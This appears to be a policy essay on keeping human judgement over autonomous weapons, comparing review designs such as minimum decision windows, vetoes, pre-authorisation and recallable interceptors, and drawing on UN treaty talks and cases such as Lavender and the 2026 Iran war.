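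According to another United Nations transcript, Israel wanted to delete a reference to the moment of engagement, arguing that planners who have chosen the specific target of an attack have already made the critical judgement. Türkiye said for the record that it understood the September text to allow autonomous self-protection within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, and not to require constant human control. Other governments may read the text differently.

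The limit on the number of engagements could still cause trouble in a saturation attack. If a commander authorised a ship's gun to engage 20 targets and 30 missiles came, the crew would need fresh approval for the last ten when there was least time for it. A sensible commander would set the number well above the largest raid that intelligence analysts expected, or tie it to the ammunition on board.

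The final report kept the principle of human control but dropped much of the detail. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Removing traceability makes it harder to build a treaty around the records that Küsters and Conradie want.

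### Who supports binding limits

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on binding rules by September. In November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted a treaty negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

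The convention's review conference ended on the morning of 21 November without a clear mandate to negotiate, after a night of concessions to Russia and the United States. Around 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", but by 3:30 both phrases were gone. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives this account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed only to "elaborate", by consensus, an instrument that might not be binding. They have until 2028, and any one of them can block the result. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

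China's position is less clear than Russia's. In September, its delegate supported continuing to develop rules under the convention, as long as everyone agreed to them. This position commits China to very little, but it does not reject limits outright.

Voluntary declarations have divided countries in a similar way. In 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China, Russia and Iran have not. China joined a separate, looser call to action at a summit in The Hague that year, but declined to sign the follow-up in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, both China and the United States declined to sign the next one, in Spain.

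The United States and Russia both worked to weaken the text in Geneva, and many of the countries asking for binding rules are American allies or partners. The diplomatic record therefore doesn't show that the United States is restrained while its rivals are not.

Supporters of a treaty may now go outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way might bind Belgium and not Russia, which is the imbalance the objection is about. If it followed the approach in the Geneva drafts, a Belgian frigate could still leave its last-line gun on automatic. The treaty would place tighter restrictions on Belgian weapons that search for targets on land, while a Russian force could use similar weapons without the same limits.

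## Which faster forms of review exist, and what does each preserve?

The crew of that Belgian frigate has other options besides approving every shot or leaving the gun on automatic. People can review an attack within a fixed few seconds, veto a shot the machine has announced, set the machine's limits the day before, approve a whole raid at once, recall an interceptor in flight, or examine the result afterwards. These designs differ in when people decide and what they know at the time.

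| Design | Who decides, and when | On what information | Delay before firing | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum decision window | Operator, after the machine's recommendation | The track and the reasons on the display | At least 5 s | Obvious conflicts, such as a "missile" that is climbing |
| Veto | Supervisor, until the shot | The track and the state of the equipment | None, or the length of a countdown | Whatever the supervisor notices in time |
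| Pre-authorisation | Commander, minutes to days earlier | Maps, flight schedules, intelligence | None | Dangers the commander foresaw |
| One approval per raid | Operator, after tracking | A picture of the whole group | About 12 s for five tracks | A wrongly identified group; sometimes an odd track within it |
| Recallable interceptor | Operator, during its flight | Newer tracks, perhaps a camera | None | Errors that show up before the last moment to abort |
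| Review afterwards | Commanders and investigators, minutes to months later | Recordings, wreckage, witnesses | None | Faults that would otherwise recur |

The 12 seconds for a group of five is the assumption used in the earlier calculation.

### A five-second minimum

ARI's Jacqueline Viteznik argues for a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack. She gives the example of a naval officer whose screen shows a fast attack boat closing on a carrier group, with a confidence score of 94%. If the officer has to answer at once, she can read the score but can't ask what the other 6% contains, or whether the radio signal behind the recommendation came from that boat. Five seconds would let her check one of these. The delay would do little harm here, since a boat at 40 knots covers only about 100 metres in that time.

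The number comes mainly from the driving studies discussed earlier. Viteznik combines them with a psychological model in which people first perceive their surroundings, then understand what they mean, then predict what will happen next. An operator who runs out of time therefore loses the prediction first, although they may need it to tell an attacker from a passing aircraft.

The five-second minimum would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Systems that defend against incoming munitions, such as Trophy and C-RAM, would be exempt. An operational commander could waive the minimum if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. ARI compares this to the existing rules for covert action and cyber operations. Commanders could also require more time, for instance near civilians. More broadly, ARI wants human approval to be the norm, so that anyone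 who wants to remove it has to justify doing so.

The exclusion for munitions depends on knowing that the target is a munition. The Tornado and the jets that the Gettysburg fired at were mistaken for missiles, so an exclusion for apparent missiles would have denied them the five-second minimum for review. Congress could reduce this problem by excluding only attacks that leave too little time for review. The minimum would then have applied to the Patriot crew, which had about a minute to decide, though Viteznik doesn't claim that five seconds would have saved the Tornado.

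The five-second period can also pass without the operator thinking about the recommendation. ARI accepts that, besides time, operators need training and a display that shows why the machine made its recommendation. The proposal also doesn't specify how to count the time when 20 recommendations appear together. If one five-second period covers them all, the operator has a quarter of a second for each. If the periods run one after another, the last one ends after 100 seconds.

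### A veto before the shot

A supervised weapon can display its chosen target and count down before it fires, which gives the supervisor time to veto the shot. If the countdown runs while the launcher is getting ready, it delays firing only when it lasts longer than that preparation, and then only by the difference.

Approval and veto differ most when no reviewer responds in time. In the earlier illustration, two reviewers could check 48 Shahed-type drones before the decision window closed. If 60 drones came, a defence that needed approval would not fire at the last 12, while one with a veto would fire at them without review. The veto protects the defended place better when reviewers fall behind, but it does not protect an airliner among the unchecked tracks.

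A supervisor must also have time to use the veto. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if it works too fast for anyone to step in. He takes this view from Human Rights Watch, although he opposes the group's call for a ban. By that test, a ship's gun could count as supervised against a slow drone but autonomous against a supersonic missile.

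A better display would help a supervisor use the seconds available. Cowen and Williams warn about automation that compensates for a growing fault until it suddenly fails. In their example, an uncrewed boat's software increases engine power to hold its speed after seaweed fouls the propeller. The speed looks normal, so the operator needs a warning that the engine is using more power to maintain it. The Gettysburg's crew needed a similar warning about their identification friend or foe (IFF) system.

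Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He proposes that operators stop trying to correct individual shots and watch for signs that the whole system is failing. A supervisor might notice, for instance, that every supposed missile appears in the direction of a friendly radar, which could have exposed the kind of interference that produced the false missile track in 2003. But a pattern emerges only after several events, so this supervision may come too late to save the first aircraft.

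### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders already use a form of pre-authorisation that they can change with one message. It consists of three standing orders:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

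Under weapons free, a crew may shoot down an aircraft that nobody can identify, such as an airliner with a broken transponder. Under weapons tight, the crew must first find evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Neither order adds a fixed delay, but identification takes time unless the computer or another unit has already done it.

Commanders can set different orders for different areas and kinds of target. A ship's commander expecting jets to return could order weapons tight along their route and weapons free elsewhere for fast objects just above the sea. The gun could then fire immediately at a sea-skimming missile, and the jets would have some protection even if their IFF failed.

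According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the area air-defence commander can delegate control of these orders to regional commanders and then to units, and should delegate it to the lowest practical level. Someone near the base can then change the order quickly when an unexpected aircraft approaches. A more senior commander may know more about other air traffic but take longer to reach, a problem that had fatal results in the case of the operator near Tehran.

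A unit under weapons hold always keeps the right to defend itself, so weapons hold could serve as the fallback when a radio fails. But that right doesn't necessarily extend to defending others. A battery could shoot down a missile aimed at itself, yet might have to let one pass towards a neighbouring town. Commanders need to decide in advance whom a unit may protect after losing contact.

They can also make the limits safer by keeping harmless aircraft away. The Air Force describes base defence zones, which extend only as far as a base's short-range weapons can reach and have their own procedures for entry, exit and identification. Aviation authorities have closed the low airspace over two American submarine bases, in Georgia and Washington State, partly to make hostile aircraft easier to identify. Harmless aircraft may still enter restricted airspace by mistake, but less often.

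Deveraux recommends a planning checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. He would let battalion or brigade commanders release the less controversial weapons, but only higher headquarters could release those that operate deep in enemy territory. Planning staffs would need certified training on each weapon. These steps take time, but they happen before the attack.

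Cook suggests judging such limits by three factors: how long a weapon could act after people lose the ability to stop it, how large and populated the area is, and how well the weapon distinguishes between targets. A weapon that does badly on one factor must do better on the others. An air-to-air missile that chases a chosen aircraft for a few minutes does well. A land mine does badly because it can kill decades later and can't distinguish a soldier from a child, although closing the area to civilians makes it less dangerous. A ship's gun in automatic mode for ten minutes while a sailor watches it would usually do far better than a mine.

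Limits protect people only if the weapon stays within them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose writing a mission's area, time period and permitted targets as rules that separate hardware enforces. Even if the weapon lost its radio link, its authority to fire would expire at the end of that period. This would prevent the weapon from exceeding its orders but not from carrying out bad ones. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that rules drafted in advance can omit something that turns out to matter. For example, the rules would not protect an ambulance helicopter if nobody had thought to include one.

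### One approval for a whole raid

An operator can also save time by approving targets as a group after they appear. The computer groups tracks that are close together and behave alike. Once the operator approves the group, the weapon assigns an interceptor to each target.

Armies already use weapons that work like this. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that release several smaller ones over a group of targets chosen by a person. Each smaller munition then picks its own target within the group. Cook asks whether a person who approves a defence against an entire artillery barrage has really "selected" every shell in it. The answer matters little for a dense barrage from an enemy position, because the group contains almost nothing but shells. It matters more when a raid crosses an air route, because the group could then include civilian aircraft.

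The operator can catch a mistake that affects the whole group, such as mistaking four returning jets for four missiles. A single airliner among 20 missiles is harder to spot. The computer should therefore show a track separately from the group if it answers an IFF query, sends a civilian code, climbs while the others descend, or follows a known air route. The approval should also cover only the tracks on the screen when the operator gives it, so that engaging an aircraft that enters the area later requires a new approval.

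### Recalling an interceptor

If an interceptor can abort its attack, the crew can launch it and review the target while the interceptor is in flight. This saves the most time when the attacker is still far away. In the earlier calculation for the supersonic missile, the interceptor covered 5 km in six seconds. At the same speed, an interceptor launched as soon as the track formed would meet the missile about 10 km out, after nearly 13 seconds. If an abort command takes a second to work, the reviewer has more than 11 seconds, enough for an eight-second check. The crew also keeps its chance of a second shot.

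The slower interceptor would fly for more than a minute and a half to reach the Shahed-type drone. If it has a camera, it might show during the flight that the target is actually a light aircraft. This would be better evidence than the crew had at launch, and they could wait for it without delaying the interception.

The crew has to decide in advance whether the interceptor should continue its attack or abort if they lose contact with it. If it continues, jamming could prevent the crew from calling off a mistaken attack on an airliner. If it aborts, jamming could protect a real attacker. A commander could set it to continue over open sea during a raid and to abort near civilian traffic.

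Cook points out that for most of history soldiers could not recall their projectiles, and many, such as gun crews, still can't. Aborting a missile may waste a weapon worth millions of dollars, though a reusable drone like Merops costs little to recall. Launching at a rival's crewed patrol aircraft is also dangerous because its pilot may see the missile coming and fire back before the reviewer cancels the attack. Near a tense border, a crew that has time should therefore usually identify such an aircraft before launching.

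### Reviewing the shot afterwards

Review after a shot is too late to save the aircraft that was hit, but it may prevent the same mistake from happening again. The fastest kind happens between waves of an attack. If the first wave lasts two minutes and the second arrives five minutes later, someone can compare the targets fired on with camera footage and reports from friendly pilots. A missing friendly aircraft or a supposed missile that left no debris would be a reason to order weapons tight, which limits fire to targets identified as hostile, before the second wave.

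Slower investigations can find faults in training or design. Deveraux would require units to report unintended engagements and would create a shared database like those used for aviation accidents, so that the weapon's developers and trainers learn of the fault along with the affected unit. He expects these investigations to become more important because the newest AI systems may be too hard to explain while they operate.

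Investigators need records of what the sensors detected, which rules applied and who changed them. Santoro argues that armed forces already distinguish an honest mistake from negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to an engineer or a procurement officer. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then bear more blame than one who followed sound procedures. The prospect of blame may make people more careful, but only if they know before the next attack that someone will investigate.

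Quick corrections can go wrong too, as the Army's new Patriot procedure did in 2003. The battalion might have noticed the danger if it had disabled the live missiles and rehearsed the order to bring launchers to ready.

New software needs a separate, much slower form of review. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute paper by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario in which an enemy covers its tanks with tyres and an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. Developers may be able to update the weapon within hours. But when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, Army policy requires a new legal review by a central office in the Army's legal branch.

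McKee and Colclough suggest three ways to speed up review. Lawyers in combat units could make the first assessment, theatre headquarters could approve some categories of change, or a small central board could put urgent cases first. The Army would also have to define which kinds of retraining count as a substantial change. Lawyers in combat units can act faster, but may lack the technical help to notice that software trained to find tanks under tyres now also attacks lorries carrying tyres.

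Legal review of a software update doesn't delay a shot, because the weapon can keep using the old software while the lawyers work. The weapon may miss more targets in the meantime, though. Blycha and colleagues want hardware to check that a weapon is still running the version the lawyers reviewed. Otherwise an update could go unnoticed and invalidate limits that a commander had set for the old version.

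### When is review worth the delay?

The earlier rule for when review does more good than harm can also give each kind of mistake its own cost. Review is then worthwhile if (the letters have new meanings here):

a × q × F > (1 − a) × d × L

Here a is the chance that the track is not hostile, q is the chance that the review catches such a mistake, and F is the harm from a wrong engagement. The review also raises the chance that a real attacker gets through by d, and L is the harm if one does.

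For a drone at the front, where friendly and civilian aircraft are rare, suppose a is 0.001, q is 0.5 and d is 0.05, and that a wrong engagement does as much harm as letting an attacker through. With both harms set at 1, the left side is 0.0005 and the right side is about 0.05, so review would do about a hundred times as much harm as good. It would be worthwhile only if it let through fewer than one attacker in 2,000.

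For an unidentified aircraft near an air route, the chance a that it is harmless might be 0.2. If q and d stay the same, F is 100 and L is 20, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.8, so review does more than 12 times as much good as harm. It would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only one error in 20, or if the delay raised a real attacker's chance of getting through by 60 percentage points. With these values of q, d, F and L, review is worthwhile unless the chance that the aircraft is harmless is below about 2%.

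The same rule can help choose between designs. Suppose a one-minute check of this aircraft would catch 80% of errors but increase the chance of a leaker by 15 percentage points. Its net benefit would be 16 − 2.4, or 13.6, compared with 9.2 for the quicker check in the example, so the longer check is better if there is time for it. If the aircraft were so close that the longer check increased the chance of a leaker by 90 percentage points and the quicker one by 20, their net benefits would be 1.6 and 6.8, and the crew should choose the quicker one.

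These figures are invented, and an operator can't estimate five quantities during an attack. Staff would have to work out the answers beforehand for each area and type of target, and update them when airliners or friendly jets arrive. Santoro argues that commanders and political leaders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to innocent people, because operators under stress would each balance them differently. His example is a patrol that has a vague warning about a white van. If soldiers can list the signs that make a van suspicious, he says, developers can build those signs into a model.

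Santoro also argues that if a situation is too unfamiliar for the machine, a frightened person with the same information is unlikely to do better. This is persuasive when the information is the same. But a reviewer may have just heard a pilot on the radio or know that an airliner took off late. Then q is higher, and his argument against approving individual shots is much weaker.

The calculation doesn't replace attackers' legal duty, noted by Blycha and colleagues, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. If a crew can check a target without losing any protection, it must do so even if mistakes are rare.

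### A mixed raid

A ship defending a port near an air route might be tracking 48 objects at once: two supersonic missiles, five subsonic ones, 40 Shahed-type drones and one unidentified aircraft. As before, the decision window is about 12 seconds for the supersonic missiles, 56 for the subsonic ones and 193 for the drones. The aircraft is 40 km away and flying at 250 metres per second, and an interceptor would have to hit it before it comes within 10 km. Tracking takes ten seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 20, which leaves 90 seconds to decide about the aircraft.

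The ship has two reviewers and uses a different form of review for each type of threat:

| Time | Automatic defence | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Fires at the two supersonic missiles | Starts checking the subsonic missiles as a group | Starts checking the aircraft |
| 12 s | Continues if a missile survives | Approves the group and turns to the drones, five at a time | Calls the aircraft and compares its route with flight plans |
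| 60 s | Same | Has approved 20 drones | Finishes with the aircraft and joins the work on the drones |
| 84 s | Same | Approves the last group | Approves the last group |

Human reviewers have now checked every target except the supersonic missiles, with more than 100 seconds left before the drones' window closes. If ten more drones appear, the reviewers will need another 12 seconds to check them in two groups.

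Approving each shot separately would be much harder, even at eight seconds per target. If the reviewers took the missiles first and still spent a minute on the aircraft, they would have time for only 33 of the 40 drones. If they spent only eight seconds on the aircraft, they could finish all 40 with one second left. The tiered scheme leaves time to check the aircraft properly because it checks the drones more superficially.

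The errors that remain also differ by tier. No crewed aircraft flies just above the sea as fast as the supersonic missiles, so the automatic defence is unlikely to kill a pilot if its tracks are accurate. But fighters can fly as fast as the subsonic missiles, so a reviewer who approves the whole group could repeat the Gettysburg's mistake. Twelve seconds might be enough to prevent this if the screen shows where friendly jets should be, but not if the reviewer has to ask.

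A private plane flying at the same speed as the drones may be the hardest thing to spot among them. The computer might distinguish it by its altitude or transponder signal. If not, an interceptor with a camera gives the crew a last chance to identify it. At the front, the 5% risk of a drone getting through meant that reviewing one was not worthwhile. In this raid the drones are slow and far away, so review adds almost no risk, and a brief look is worthwhile even if nearly all of them are hostile.

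The scheme relies on the computer to sort targets into the right tier. A crewed aircraft wrongly measured as supersonic would get no review. The ship could require matching speed measurements from two separate sensors before automatic fire, but waiting for the second measurement would use some of the 12 seconds.

### Does a decision made hours earlier count as human judgement?

The automatic shots in this raid follow from a decision someone made before the missiles appeared. Deveraux, who follows Robert Work's standard, thinks such a decision is enough if trained staff planned the attack. He classes stopping incoming missiles separately, as teamwork between people and machines.

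Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, compares pre-authorisation to an advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for situations too fast for careful thought. Devitt notes that practice can speed up gut reactions but not deliberate reasoning, so she would have people examine the machine's choices in slowed-down simulations before they authorise it. Deciding early has the advantage of allowing this slower review, which would be impossible during a real missile attack.

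Others on this side appeal to more familiar cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* compares the commander to an investor who sets the prices at which a computer may buy and sell shares and remains responsible for each trade. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) draws a comparison with an expert archer, who controls a shot by preparing it, sensing the wind and releasing the arrow during a lull. The archer can't steer the arrow after releasing it, but hardly anyone would say the arrow chose its target.

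An archer sees the target and releases the arrow moments later, so that comparison suits a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft better than a gun left on automatic overnight. An investor decides on prices without seeing the individual trades, which is closer to pre-authorisation. The comparison shows that someone can be responsible for a result without having judged each event, but it doesn't show that the person judged well enough to justify killing somebody.

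In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) draw on mission command, under which officers explain their aims and limits and trust subordinates to choose the means. They think insisting on control over each action would force advanced robots to work like simpler machines, but they conclude that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A lieutenant who realises that an order no longer serves its purpose can call headquarters, but an automatic gun will keep following its settings unless engineers have built in a way to detect the change.

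People who answer "no" want someone to judge the actual target. Devitt quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, who says the person who verifies a target and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, as well as training and good information. By her account, the ICRC also calls for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Cook asks whether a person has still selected a target if the machine attacks it hours, days or weeks after receiving its instructions. By then, the target may have surrendered, moved next to a school or turned out to be someone else.

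A last-second approval doesn't necessarily meet Asaro's standard either. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike, exercising little or no judgement. A careful decision the day before may involve more thought than a hurried one at the console, but the operator may have newer information.

Advance care directives are useful when a patient can no longer answer. A commander usually can, unless the attack is too fast or the radio has failed. The comparison therefore supports pre-authorisation for the supersonic missiles in the raid, but not for the unidentified aircraft, which the crew had 90 seconds to ask about. The two cases also differ morally because patients decide what happens to their own bodies, while a commander decides who else may die.

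A person who authorises automatic fire in advance is judging a kind of target in expected conditions. This is a good substitute for judging the particular target when the conditions haven't changed and almost nothing else fits the description. A sailor who looks at an empty sea and switches the gun to automatic for ten minutes comes close to this. Approving the same setting a week earlier is a much weaker substitute, because nobody yet knows about that day's flights.

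Devitt's account of responsibility leads to a similar limit. She holds people responsible for consequences they could reasonably foresee, and leaves open whether autonomous weapons will be predictable enough. A commander who knows that an airliner crosses the area every morning should foresee that an automatic gun might hit it. If a storm diverted the airliner into the area, the commander may not be to blame for the original order, but anyone who learns of the diversion in time has a new decision to make.

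## Can an exception for urgent cases be kept narrow?

A rule that requires human review except in urgent defence depends on what counts as "urgent" and "defence". If commanders can apply those words to most attacks, review will seldom happen. The US air war against Islamic State in Syria is a useful precedent because people approved every strike, but an exception for self-defence let them skip most of the usual checks.

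### Self-defence strikes in Syria

Task Force 9, a secret American special operations unit, ran ground operations in Syria. Before an air strike, drones normally watched the target, analysts looked for civilians, and military lawyers checked that the attack was legal. Troops in immediate danger could skip much of this. A New York Times investigation, excerpted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Task Force 9*, reported that by late 2018 the unit claimed self-defence for about 80% of the strikes it called in, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front line. The 80% figure comes from one Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes.

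A high share doesn't prove abuse, because troops supporting an offensive may face constant attacks. Stronger evidence comes from a spreadsheet in which Air Force lawyers compared the unit's justifications with drone footage. The unit appeared to have added details that would make a strike legal, such as a man with a gun, when the footage didn't show them. But a soldier may see a gun that a drone misses, and the officers who had doubts felt they lacked the evidence to press the matter.

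Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed strikes, defends the practice in Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argues that self-defence strikes don't stretch the rules, because "they are the rules". Ordinary approval can take hours, days or weeks, which is too slow for troops under attack. He also argues that the enemy need not be close, giving the examples of gun trucks closing in from miles away, an artillery piece within range, and a commander coordinating further attacks.

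If the trucks are 8 km away and driving at 60 km/h, they will arrive in eight minutes, so someone can estimate how long there is to decide. The commander's next attack might come that night or the following month, which allows no comparable estimate. Bryant's rules nevertheless treat both cases as self-defence.

The unit's best-known strike killed civilians at Baghuz on 18 March 2019. A U.S. Army review found that Islamic State had launched a counterattack, that allied Syrian fighters had asked for defensive air support, and that the American commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. It concluded that nobody had broken the law of war or the rules of engagement. According to the Times, a drone with a high-definition camera was filming the same ground, but the people watching its video in Qatar didn't know a strike was coming. Even if the emergency was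 real, a brief exchange with the viewers in Qatar might have saved lives.

### Defence far from home

An exception for self-defence applies wherever the protected force goes. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the cruiser was inside Iranian territorial waters, as Admiral Crowe acknowledged four years later. The crew had little time partly because the ship was so close to an Iranian airport. The Pentagon's exemption for local defence would cover an automatic gun on a ship in that position, because "local" means close to the ship, not close to the ship's own country.

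Israeli tanks have likewise used the Trophy protection system inside Gaza. But Trophy fires only at projectiles about to hit the tank, so taking it into enemy territory doesn't expand what it can attack.

Networks also widen the exception by letting a ship shoot at a threat to something far away. The SM-6 interceptor can hit targets beyond the ship's own horizon, and in a 2016 test the US Navy used one to sink a decommissioned frigate, so the same missile can be used for defense or attack. But distance usually leaves time for review. A subsonic missile 200 km from its target needs nearly 11 minutes to reach it. A law that exempted only shots with a very short decision window would still require review for most of these long-range engagements, without having to define "local".

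Attacks on launchers are the clearest example of an attack on enemy territory being called defensive. From January 2024, American forces repeatedly destroyed Houthi missiles on the ground in Yemen, and CENTCOM described many of these strikes as self-defence because the Houthis were preparing to fire at ships. That description may well have been legally correct. The strikes also made military sense, since a ship's crew would much rather destroy a missile on its launcher than have less than a minute to stop it in flight.

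A missile still on its launcher isn't on its way, though, and officers had time to decide on these attacks. If an exception for automatic fire covered launchers, a drone could search a country for them and attack whatever resembled one. The directive helps to prevent this by referring to weapons that "intercept" attempted attacks. A broader phrase, such as "defend against missile threats", would not.

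### An enemy who stages the emergency

In 1982, Israel flew drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley that looked like attacking aircraft on Syrian radar. Syrian crews revealed their positions by switching on their radars and firing, and Israeli forces then destroyed most of the batteries. Russia's decoys over Ukraine similarly draw fire away from armed drones.

An enemy could also try to make a defence hit the wrong aircraft. In September 2018, Syrian air defences firing at Israeli jets shot down a Russian reconnaissance aircraft and killed all 15 people aboard. Russia accused the Israeli pilots of using the Russian plane as cover, which Israel denied.

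People operated the Syrian weapons in both cases, so human approval doesn't reliably defeat deception. Automatic fire may be easier to exploit if an enemy learns its settings and builds a decoy to match them. ARI warns that opponents can manipulate a machine's inputs until relying on autonomy becomes a weakness. A commander could limit the damage by capping the number of automatic shots, but the enemy could then send enough decoys to reach the cap before the real attack. It is safer to keep airliners and friendly aircraft out of the area where the weapon may fire automatically, so that a successful trick wastes ammunition without killing anyone.

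### Urgency that commanders create

Urgency can come from a missile in flight or from commanders who demand more targets per day than their reviewers can examine. Considering what would happen if everyone waited helps tell these cases apart. The missile would hit, while the commanders' attack would usually happen later, although a target might sometimes escape.

The best-known example of chosen urgency is Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, and his article is now in the record of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it early in the war despite knowing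 that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Officers who spent 20 seconds on a name often checked little more than whether the target was male.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that the system was a database for comparing intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts examined each target independently.

If Abraham's sources are right, nothing about the targets required a 20-second check. Forty officers working eight hours a day could have spent five minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about ten days. The sources also said the army often waited for a suspect to go home before bombing him. Some suspects might have escaped during a longer review, but that is a different kind of harm from letting a missile hit a ship.

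### The Iran war

American forces used AI to speed up targeting on a larger scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He added that people would always decide what to shoot and when. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee in May that wider use of AI had reduced the time needed to coordinate targeting.

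The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps people find targets. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer because many people can work at once. A hundred reviewers on eight-hour shifts could spend 48 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while ten reviewers could spend less than five minutes.

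The United States and Israel had a military reason to hurry, since hitting many targets at once gives the enemy less chance to move weapons or fire back. But they chose when to start the war, so staff could have checked buildings and other fixed targets in the preceding weeks. Staff had less time to check Iranian launchers that moved after the first strikes.

The worst known error of the campaign was a first-day strike on a fixed target, a girls' school in Minab. According to Brian Hudson, an opinion writer for Foreign Policy in Focus, Iranian authorities reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths, and an initial American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that the school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guards base but had been separate from it since 2016. The school had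 a website and appeared on Google Maps.

A preliminary investigation attributed the mistaken strike on the school to outdated intelligence. According to Just Security, later reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. Nobody has publicly established that Maven or any other AI system contributed to the mistake. If the later reports are right, the military already had the information it needed to stop the strike. The target was a building, so another hour of checking would not have meant losing it.

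### What Congress has asked

The school strike brought the speed of targeting to Congress's attention. In March, a group of senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the school and other civilian casualties. At a Senate hearing in April, Hegseth defended the use of AI in targeting, saying "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a sailor overseeing an automatic gun would seem to satisfy the rule. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use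 AI. That could catch a machine's mistake, but it would not have saved the school if the other source had been an equally old map. A requirement for recent, independent evidence would have been more useful there.

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since urged lawmakers to ask defence officials how they use AI for targeting and how they protect civilians.

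David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, thinks the crucial distinction is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain", Task & Purpose reports. In Cooper's account, AI supported the kill chain in the Iran campaign but did not control it. But a reviewer with too many targets can lose control even if it is never formally handed to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) therefore also calls for human control over speed and scale, and for systems to be kept within people's cognitive capacities. It recommends a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have such safeguards.

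Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills deals with the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. This could undermine an exception for cases with no time for approval. A commander who gave ten reviewers 1,000 targets a day could truthfully say the reviewers had no time to examine each one properly. Congress could prevent this by counting only the time an incoming weapon leaves for approval and ignoring deadlines that come from a force's own plans.

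### Limits on where and what

Restricting the exception to materiel targets would exclude systems that target individuals, as critics say Lavender does, but it would still cover attacks on missile launchers, trucks and crewed aircraft, which all count as materiel. A much narrower exception would cover only weapons already in flight towards the protected place. Crews would then have to approve fire at a crewed aircraft. They can often detect one far enough away to have time for this, but they might lose a ship if an aircraft appeared at close range.

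Engineers could also build the time limit into the weapon. Its computer already has to estimate when a target will arrive, so it could withhold automatic fire until the crew had less than, say, 15 seconds to decide. The weapon could then fire automatically at a supersonic missile as soon as the system had tracked it. It could do so against a slow drone only if the drone appeared nearby or the crew ignored it for several minutes. Investigators could tell whether the crew had ignored a drone by checking when the system first detected it.

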